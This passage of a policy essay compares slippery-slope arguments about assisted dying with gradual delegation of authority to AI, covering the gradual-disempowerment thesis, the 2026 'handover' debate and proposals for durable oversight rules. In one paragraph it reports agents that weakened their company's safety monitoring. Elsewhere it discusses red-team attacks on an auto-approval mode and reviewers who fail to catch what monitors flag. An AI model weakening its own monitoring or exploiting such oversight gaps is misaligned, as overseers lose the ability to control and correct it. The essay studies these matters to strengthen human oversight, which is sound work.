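Opponents of assisted dying reply that these laws affect third parties too, because disabled people may feel pressure to die. Colburn responds by citing three reviews published between 2012 and 2016, which found no sign that vulnerable patients received assisted deaths at disproportionate rates. The reviews are good evidence about who used the laws, but not about whether legislators would later widen them, and they predate Canada's 2021 expansion.

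Equality litigation, one of the main forces that widened assisted dying, has no direct counterpart in AI either. Jean Truchon could argue that the law discriminated against him, but an AI system has no right to equal treatment. Nobody appears to have persuaded a court that a person has a right to be judged by a machine. The closest argument is the comparison with pharmacists and telehealth doctors in Utah's memorandum, which a regulator may find persuasive but is free to reject. Equality law seems more likely to restrict AI, because people can sue over a system that discriminates.

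### Systems that improve, spread and overstep

Limits on assisted dying mostly reflect a judgement about which deaths the law should permit, and new data rarely settle that. Many limits on AI reflect doubts about whether the system is good enough, and data can remove those doubts. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that supporters of delegation often cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If people set a limit only because a system was unreliable, they would have wanted it lifted once the system became reliable.

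So for AI it matters whether a widening of authority follows good evidence or comes before it. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, including a consultant who works on underwater vehicles for energy companies. He said engineers had extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. Utah also approved new prescriptions ahead of the results from its first pilot. Anthropic could at least cite an experiment when it made auto mode the default.

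Delegation to AI can also be harder to undo. Doctors decide on assisted deaths one patient at a time, but a change to an AI system's default settings can reach every user within days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase in September. Such a company could go back to human programmers only slowly and at great expense. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck, delegate more, and lose the expertise they need to challenge the results. The paper argues for this loop without measuring it, but several people Bosch and colleagues interviewed had similar worries. A banker said that employees who hand their core thinking to AI lose the ability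 to evaluate what it produces. Another interviewee feared that companies that sideline junior engineers now will run short of senior ones later.

Assisted dying and AI lending differ in what is hard to reverse. Nobody can undo an assisted death, but a parliament could repeal the law, and doctors would still know how to care for dying patients. When an AI decides on loans, a wrong refusal is easy to correct, but a bank that has dismissed its loan officers can't quickly return to human decisions.

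An AI agent can also interpret its own instructions too broadly. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Assisted dying has no equivalent. Doctors, judges and patients can all put pressure on a limit, but they are people whom a court can question and punish. Limits on AI may need to restrain the system as well as the people who want to use it.

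### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most far-reaching slope argument about AI. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through ordinary decisions to delegate, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or any plot by AI systems.

They start from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems depend on their work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. Soldiers and police can refuse an order. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output pays for labour, and consumers, who mostly live on those wages, account for around 70 per cent of spending.

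If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. AI systems may also act on harmful incentives that already exist, such as the incentive to make products addictive, more effectively than people do.

Competition drives each step. A company that insists on human control of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. Expectations add to this pressure, because people who think AI will soon do a job stop training for it, which gives employers even more reason to automate.

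Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy system to correct a failing one, for instance by having the state tax AI profits and share them out, moves the problem. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their taxes, so the state would have more power over them than before. They add that influence between systems has never inherently favoured human interests, and cite the tobacco industry's use of its profits to sway politicians and public opinion. In the worst case, people could no longer get enough resources to survive. They concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

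This is a more extreme form of Volokh's political power mechanism, because the first step weakens voters in general, including those who would otherwise stop the next step.

Dependence alone doesn't establish the thesis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists accumulated delegation as one route to disempowerment but distinguishes low human influence at a given moment from a permanent loss of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that deferring to an AI system is not disempowering by itself. A programmer may approve nearly all of an agent's requests simply because the agent is good. The same paper suggests an intermediate stage in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even though the teams' output reflects human values less well.

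### What critics of the thesis say

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, each loss of influence leads to another while the public looks on. Jedlička expects people to notice and organise. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also doubts that the process would be uniform, because Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions. He therefore thinks futures that branch or reverse are more likely than one long decline, although some of them could involve serious social conflict.

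Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a different reply in a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said that someone who believed five or ten years ago that AI would sideline humans would have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than we see now, had they been told what AI can do today. He conceded that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

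The record of assisted dying supports Jedlička on one point, that resistance works often enough to make a forecast without it incomplete. Canadian MPs stopped an expansion already scheduled in law, and American states passed their insurance rules after the president had tried to discourage them. But the Luddites are an awkward example for him, since he grants that such revolts often had only a brief effect and mechanised weaving spread anyway. Military AI also fits Kulveit and colleagues' account of competition rather well.

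A deeper problem with using any of this history is that the thesis predicts resistance will fail after institutions stop needing people, and they still need people today. Successful resistance now is therefore weak evidence against the thesis, as is the low unemployment that Ball cites. The thesis is hard to refute because it allows everything to look normal until late, which is a reason to ask its supporters for earlier signs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of national output that goes to AI.

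### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, people who build AI argued publicly about how much to delegate to it. On 11 November, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, criticised what she called "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to a benevolent AI. She quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with human values. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that. A week later, Ball (2026) published a version of his lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, stating that the views were his own.

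On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Critics told her that this would start a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

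The report also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. That same month, he refused to lift Anthropic's ban on such weapons for the Pentagon. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions than AI would.

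Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that rival executives "repeat slogans" about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its reporting. All these executives sell systems that do more and more without supervision, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

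Amodei's distinction is a sound answer to the logical version of the slippery slope argument. Accepting a self-driving car doesn't commit anyone to accepting a machine as head of government. The distinction is a less complete answer to the prediction that one step will lead to the next, because governing consists largely of tasks. Officials assess benefit claims, draft regulations and decide which companies to inspect. A government could delegate each of these tasks to AI for good reasons and end up with ministers who approve decisions they no longer understand. The word "governing" is also as open to interpretation as "unbearable" or "appropriate", so practice could change while the rule stayed the same.

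Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know a handover is unpopular and a poor solution but have nothing better to offer. The only alternative he considers at least as good is not building superintelligent AI at all. If he is right, the companies publicly oppose a handover but have no plan for avoiding one.

### "Incrementally release the human"

People in ordinary companies discuss a much smaller handover, and do so more openly. The consultant on underwater vehicles told Bosch and colleagues that people must always be involved at the start, but that as confidence in a system grows, "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". Only he used that phrase, but interviewees in education technology and business software also expected people to move from approving each action to supervising more generally. Eighteen interviews are too few to establish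 how common such plans are.

In these remarks, as in Utah, the later steps are planned, whereas slippery slope arguments usually warn of steps that nobody intends. Planning makes further delegation more likely, but it also lets people argue over the conditions in advance. The consultant's condition was that confidence should come first, and his own story of the runaway vehicle shows how engineers can skip that condition.

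Other interviewees worked under firmer rules. A bank required human review for every AI system. In defence surveillance, national law made people responsible for lethal decisions. The interviewee in that field said people kept this role because of the law rather than the technology, and he expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict.

### Which slope arguments hold up

The best-supported slippery-slope argument about AI is that human approval will become a formality. The evidence for it comes mainly from AI, especially from the testers who approved dangerous commands. Assisted dying adds more to the argument that loosely worded limits can shift without a vote. It also supports the fear that each exception becomes a reason for the next, as happened with Australia's time limits. Regulators can expect companies to cite each approved use of AI as a reason to approve the next.

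The record suggests that a first permission does not make the worst outcome inevitable. Oregon's core limit has held for almost three decades, and surveys in the Netherlands and Flanders found no rise in life-ending without a request after legalisation. Similarly, growth in the number of automated decisions does not by itself show that limits on AI authority have eroded.

Predictions that lawsuits will overturn limits on AI, as they did Canada's limits on assisted dying, also look weak without an equivalent of the patient's equality claim. Commercial competition is a better reason to expect limits on AI to fall, but assisted dying offers almost no guidance on its effects.

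Where limits on assisted dying held, voters, doctors and legislators defended them, and their power didn't depend on the outcome. The gradual disempowerment thesis is that AI will take that power away, so these cases leave it mostly untested. Canada's example is therefore reassuring about AI only while the people who might refuse to give AI more authority can still enforce their refusal.

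## How to design limits that last

People can keep the ability to refuse for longer if they design limits to resist erosion, and the cases suggest eight ways to do so. Nobody has tested the eight together, and much of the evidence for them comes from places that lacked them. Each also has a drawback, so a firm that sorts its email with AI needs few of them, while a hospital or an army needs most.

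### Say what the limit is for

If a rule includes its reason, people can check a new case against that reason as well as the wording. The EU Court of Justice reasoned this way in the SCHUFA case, when it refused to let lenders and credit agencies avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting a decision between them. Words like "unbearable" and "appropriate" give later readers much less guidance.

When the reason for a limit is stated, people also know what evidence would justify lifting it. For example, better test results would count in favour of lifting Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, but not its ban on mass surveillance. Governments already face a similar requirement when they suspend rules for a trial. Ranchordás (2021) reports in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that the law authorising a trial normally has to state the trial's aim, length and criteria for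 judging it, although lawmakers don't do this consistently.

Stating a reason can also weaken a limit. Once Victoria had justified a longer limit for people with neurodegenerative disease, that exception became an argument for a longer limit for everyone. Politicians may agree on a limit but want it for different reasons. New Zealand's six-month rule passed even though the bill's sponsor never believed in it, and an argument over the rule's purpose might have lost the bill its majority. In such cases, drafters can at least write down what evidence would justify a change, since people with different motives may still agree on that.

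### Check irreversible decisions before they take effect

A later review can correct a refused loan but not an assisted death or an air strike. Dutch and Belgian committees read the file after the patient has died, so their findings can only protect later patients. Work on AI increasingly makes the same distinction. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate control, which people exercise before or during an action, from oversight. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that deleting a database or making a financial trade needs stricter limits than drafting an email, because those actions are hard to undo. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, would also consider how serious the consequences are, how urgent the decision is, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether an attacker might interfere.

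Checks before an action delay it, which is why Oregon exempted patients close to death from its waiting periods. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. If waiting can cause irreversible harm, as in defence against incoming missiles, prior review of each action may be the wrong check.

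Prior review also fails when there is too much of it, as it did with the paid testers who approved dangerous commands. One remedy is to ask people about fewer and larger decisions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a mode in which Claude Code presents its whole plan for approval before it starts. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they spot more dangers, because some probably just want a different feature.

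A sensible plan can still contain a disastrous step, so a few actions need their own limits. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Keep the power to widen away from those who gain by it

An outside body has less reason to approve what a company wants than the company itself or the people it pays. OpenAI and Google set their own limits on military work, and the contractors in Medicare's WISeR trial pay the clinicians who check their refusals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a third party issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, so that other people don't have to rely on its developer's word. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) calls for inspectors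 general, the internal watchdogs of American federal agencies, to check afterward whether major regulations delivered what officials had forecast.

Outside testers can also withhold some of their tests from the developer. Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's auto mode, shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, and then tried others that the company had never seen. The improved version caught about half of these attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic could not have tuned the system to these attacks, so the result is better evidence of a general improvement than repeating the first test would have been, although Anthropic still decided what to do with it.

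Outsiders take longer and know less about the system. They may not be disinterested either. A regulator whose job is to encourage innovation, for example, will want its pilots to succeed. Disinterested people don't always favour caution, and judges did more than anyone to widen assisted dying though they had nothing to gain from it. Separating the roles therefore removes only one common motive for widening. Inside a company, a simple way to do this is to stop any team whose targets depend on automation from approving more of it.

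### Make permissions expire and protections last

Permission to delegate should lapse unless somebody renews it. Canada did the reverse when it put a sunset clause on a restriction. The advantage, as Underhill and Ayres (2022) explain in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, is that when a law ends by default, those who want to keep it have to make the case. Safeguards should stay in force unless somebody repeals them. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Long-Standing Texas Act* describes an American order under which energy regulations lapse unless agencies review and extend them. Under a rule like that, an understaffed agency can lose a protection by falling behind.

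Research on sunset clauses should lower expectations, though, because it finds that legislators usually renew what was due to expire (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, 2022). The USA Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, had 16 sections due to expire in December 2005, and Congress reauthorised the Act several times after very little evaluation. A committee of British MPs spent 32 minutes considering whether to renew a set of counter-terrorism powers for five years. Twelve American states abandoned their regular sunset reviews for reasons including cost, lobbying by interest groups, and disappointment at how few agencies the reviews closed.

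An end date might even help a bad permission get through, because opponents expect a second chance to stop it. Underhill and Ayres tested this with 1,639 American adults, who read a proposed law with no sunset clause, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation. The clauses did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants were members of the public reading short descriptions, so legislators trading votes may behave differently.

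Molloy and colleagues conclude that a sunset clause works only if it is clearly drafted and a serious review comes before the vote, for instance by an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature. *There Goes the Sun* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2026) describes a demanding version in Texas. A state agency first evaluates itself, then the staff of a separate commission analyse it independently, and the commission holds public hearings. The agency closes unless lawmakers act.

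The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a think-tank summary of research on about 60 years of state data, also concludes that sunset laws need a real threat of expiry to work. Its headline estimate is that income per person rose by about 27 per cent within ten years of a state adopting sunset laws. That is hard to believe, and the effect shrinks considerably when the researchers exclude poorly matched states.

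Another reason to set an end date for AI permissions is that the systems change so quickly that two-year-old evidence may describe a different product. Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws should be normal in some well-defined areas, and AI permissions look like one of them. However, end dates create uncertainty for people who come to depend on the service. A patient shouldn't lose a prescription because a legislature didn't renew the law in time, so the rule should let existing users finish or transfer what they have started.

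### Publish what the reviewers do

Outsiders can't judge a human check without knowing how often reviewers refuse, how often they overrule the system, and how long they spend on each case. Canada's refusal figures showed that its assessors did more than sign forms. Such figures are scarce for AI, but Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

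*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but no longer provide it. It recommends tracking the quality of overrides, the number of cases that reviewers escalate, and reports of near misses. It also suggests checking whether reviewers could change outcomes.

An override rate is more informative when compared with an independent estimate of the system's error rate. Suppose auditors find that a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, but its reviewers overrule it in only 0.5 per cent. Even if every override is correct, the reviewers are missing nine in ten errors.

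Publishing such numbers may lead people to work on improving the numbers themselves. Reviewers can leave a file open while they do something else, or refuse a few good applications to look strict. A short review also isn't necessarily careless. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. An average review time would not show whether reviewers had focused in this way or just skimmed, so regulators should publish review times without setting quotas for them.

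### Plant errors to test the reviewers

A direct way to test a reviewer is to slip a case with a known mistake into their work. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such tests with checklists. A checklist can confirm that the reviewer has had training and that a stop button exists, but not that the reviewer would notice when to press it.

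Reviewers' own assessments of their work are not a reliable measure of how well they are doing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular code.

The choice of planted errors matters, because the cases that confuse an AI system may also confuse people. Ghanem measures this with a ratio:

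ρ = P(error escapes) / [P(system errs) × P(reviewer misses a planted error)]

Suppose a system makes a serious error in 1 per cent of cases and its reviewers miss 10 per cent of planted errors. If these failures are unrelated, ρ is 1 and 0.1 per cent of cases contain an uncaught error. If ρ is 3, the share rises to 0.3 per cent, even though the reviewers' test scores are the same. Ghanem adds that reviewers who see the system's answer before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. Testers should therefore plant the system's past mistakes, and reviewers should sometimes judge a case before seeing the system's answer.

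Planted errors take staff time and may annoy the people being tested. They can also do damage if nobody catches one and it takes effect. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the text on the screen. In assisted dying, inventing a patient would be hard to defend, but a second committee could review old files with some details altered.

### Tighten automatically when results get worse

Institutions seldom take back a permission once people rely on it, but they are more likely to do so if they agree in advance on a result that will restore the stricter rule. In a small example, Claude Code returns to manual approval if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. This gets a person's attention, but in Anthropic's own experiment people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the model did, so manual approval may be the weaker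 check. A trigger should either lead to a check that has been shown to be better or stop the work.

One problem is that some good systems will lose their permission through bad luck. A more serious problem is that a company facing an automatic penalty for errors has a reason to find fewer of them or to classify them as minor. Someone outside the company should therefore count the serious errors, and the trigger should exclude near misses that the company reports itself.

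### Let affected people challenge a decision

Appeals against American insurers' refusals of nursing facility care nearly always succeed, but most people never appeal. Many don't know that they can, or that an algorithm was involved. A useful right of challenge therefore starts with telling people that an algorithm was used and why it produced its result. It also needs a named person with the power to change the decision, as California requires when an insurer refuses treatment.

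Naming one person as responsible for oversight is better than naming a group. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) applied a template for documenting oversight to examples from four fields. In the hiring example, the template revealed that two people were formally responsible, which created a risk that each would leave problems to the other.

Appeals cost money, and confident, educated people use them most. Canada's experience with assisted dying also gives a good reason to object to a right of appeal, because legal challenges were the main way its limits widened. But those challenges came from people the limits excluded, and for AI, the right can belong to the person the decision is about. A lender that wants to automate more refusals can ask the regulator, so it doesn't need a new right to sue.

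### What a clean record proves

Stages and triggers depend on numbers, and small samples are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system renew prescriptions, and doctors find no serious errors in the first 250 cases. A serious error here is a renewal that could cause lasting harm and that a careful doctor would have stopped.

If the system's true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of 250 clean cases is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1.2 per cent. So at the 95 per cent confidence level, 250 clean cases rule out only error rates above about 1.2 per cent, or 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 decisions. This upper bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of clean cases. With 1,250 clean cases, it falls to about 0.24 per cent, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 decisions.

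These figures hold only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a share s, the bound becomes roughly 3/(n × s). For 250 clean cases, the bound is 1.5 per cent if reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors, and nearly 9 per cent if they catch 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate until somebody has tested how many errors the reviewers catch.

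Noticing that a system has become worse takes more cases still. Suppose its normal error rate is 0.5 per cent (p₀) and it doubles to 1 per cent (p₁). The number of reviewed cases needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, is approximately:

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

This comes to about 1,600 reviewed renewals. If doctors review one renewal in ten, the system will have made 16,000 decisions by the time they reach that number, about 160 of them with serious errors. At 100 renewals a day, this will take more than five months.

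### A sample rule

The rule below uses the sizes of Utah's first two stages, 250 and 1,000 cases, and adds statistical requirements. It assumes that the regulator has measured how often doctors make serious errors in the same work and will accept a rate of 0.5 per cent. Each group of drugs moves through the stages separately.

| Stage | What the system does | Human check | Evidence needed to move on |
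|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommends renewals | A doctor decides each case before it takes effect | No serious errors in 250 cases, and reviewers catch at least 45 of 50 planted errors |
| 2 | Issues renewals | A doctor reviews every case within a day | At most one serious error in 1,250 cases, counting stage 1, and reviewers pass the same test again |
| 3 | Issues renewals | Doctors review a random 10 per cent | No further stage |

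The permission ends after twelve months unless an outside body renews it, and these conditions tighten it sooner:

- If reviewers find 13 serious errors within a block of 1,600 reviewed cases in stage 3, that drug group returns to stage 2.
- If an error kills or permanently injures a patient, the group returns to stage 1 while outsiders investigate.
- If reviewers catch fewer than 40 of 50 planted errors in a later test, the company has to retrain or replace them, and cases they have reviewed since their last pass no longer count as evidence.
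- If the company substantially changes the system, the new version starts at stage 1.

Drugs that could kill a patient within days of a wrong renewal never leave stage 1.

The second threshold allows one serious error because a stricter one would reject too many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, a fifth of the acceptable 0.5 per cent, has only a 29 per cent chance of making no serious errors in 1,250 cases, but a 64 per cent chance of making at most one. The regulator loses little assurance by allowing one error. Reviewers who catch 45 of 50 planted errors probably catch at least 80 per cent of all such errors. After adjusting for those they miss, one error in 1,250 cases gives an upper bound of about 0.47 per cent on the true rate, which is still acceptable.

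The rule also has to limit retries. A system with a 1 per cent error rate has about an 8 per cent chance of passing the first stage by luck, but a 29 per cent chance of passing at least once in four attempts. The company should get one retry, after it has explained what it fixed, and the failed batch should stay on the public record.

In a block of 1,600 reviewed cases, reviewers should find about eight errors if the rate is still 0.5 per cent and sixteen if it has doubled. A trigger set at 13 errors detects the doubling about 80 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm about 6 per cent of the time. If reviewers miss a fifth of errors, it detects the doubling only about half the time, which is another reason to keep testing the reviewers. If the error rate suddenly rose to 5 per cent, the thirteenth error would appear after only about 260 reviewed cases.

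This rule would take a lot of doctors' time. With nine groups of drugs, doctors would review 11,250 renewals before the last group reached stage 3. At three minutes each, that is about 560 hours, and rarely used drugs might never reach that stage. The rule also can't show whether patients are better off, because it has no comparison group. Ranchordás gives the example of a trial that raises the speed limit on some motorways and compares them with others where the old limit still applies. A regulator could similarly assign some patients at random to ordinary renewals. Ranchordás also warns that results from a trial may not generalise, so one carefully selected company's success is weak evidence about the next.

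### When strict limits cost too much

A limit that keeps out a good system also does harm. If doctors make serious errors in 0.5 per cent of renewals and an AI system makes them in 0.1 per cent, keeping 100,000 renewals with doctors causes 400 extra serious errors. The people harmed would be hard to identify, and nobody would blame the limit.

Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it advises regulators to ask whether people are in a position to intervene, instead of requiring them to approve every action. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes its warning that such approval requirements "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic also finds that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupt it, so the AI can pause the work too.

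Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The comparison isn't controlled, since users choose their own mode and may do so according to the task.

Anthropic is right about approving every action, and none of the eight choices requires that. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue that agents need more than a human in the loop, and discuss auditing, real-time monitoring and steering as oversight practices. But "in a position to intervene" can be interpreted as loosely as "appropriate levels of human judgment" unless somebody tests whether overseers can intervene. Gaube and colleagues write that overseers need the right information, have to notice and correctly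 interpret the warning signs, and must have both the authority and a practical way to act. They add that people are bad at watching passively for long periods. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A fixed amount of review can also be too much for one system and too little for another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases but 29.6 per cent of the other's. It makes more sense for the law to set the tolerable error rate and the required evidence, and to let those determine the amount of review.

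### Telling justified widening from erosion

For checking a forecast, any loosening counts as erosion. Someone who has to decide whether to accept a particular change needs a narrower test, which separates a change with good reasons behind it from one that merely became easy. These questions should help:

1. Did somebody openly decide to make the change, or did practice shift first and the rule follow?
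2. Does the original reason for the limit no longer apply to the new cases?
3. Did the evidence come before the change, and does it concern the kind of case that the change adds?
4. Would the evidence have revealed a problem, given the number of cases and how many errors the reviewers catch?
5. Did someone who doesn't profit from the change approve it?
6. Can the people affected find out about it and object?
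7. Can the institution still go back, and does it still have people who know how to do the work?

Oregon's decision to exempt patients with less than fifteen days to live from its waiting period was well justified. Legislators voted for it openly, and a waiting period meant to allow second thoughts serves little purpose if the patient will die before it ends. Google's removal of its weapons pledge was poorly justified, because the company decided alone, stood to gain, and cited competition instead of any evidence that the original concern had gone away.

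The answers for other changes are mixed. Utah openly approved an AI system to write acne prescriptions, on mostly stricter terms than it first set for prescription renewals, but it did so before the supporting evidence was available. Anthropic tested auto mode before making it the default, and users can switch back, but practice had changed before the rule did, and the company was judging its own product. Mixed answers are a reason to grant a narrower permission for a shorter time, and to have someone independent collect the missing evidence before the permission comes up for renewal.
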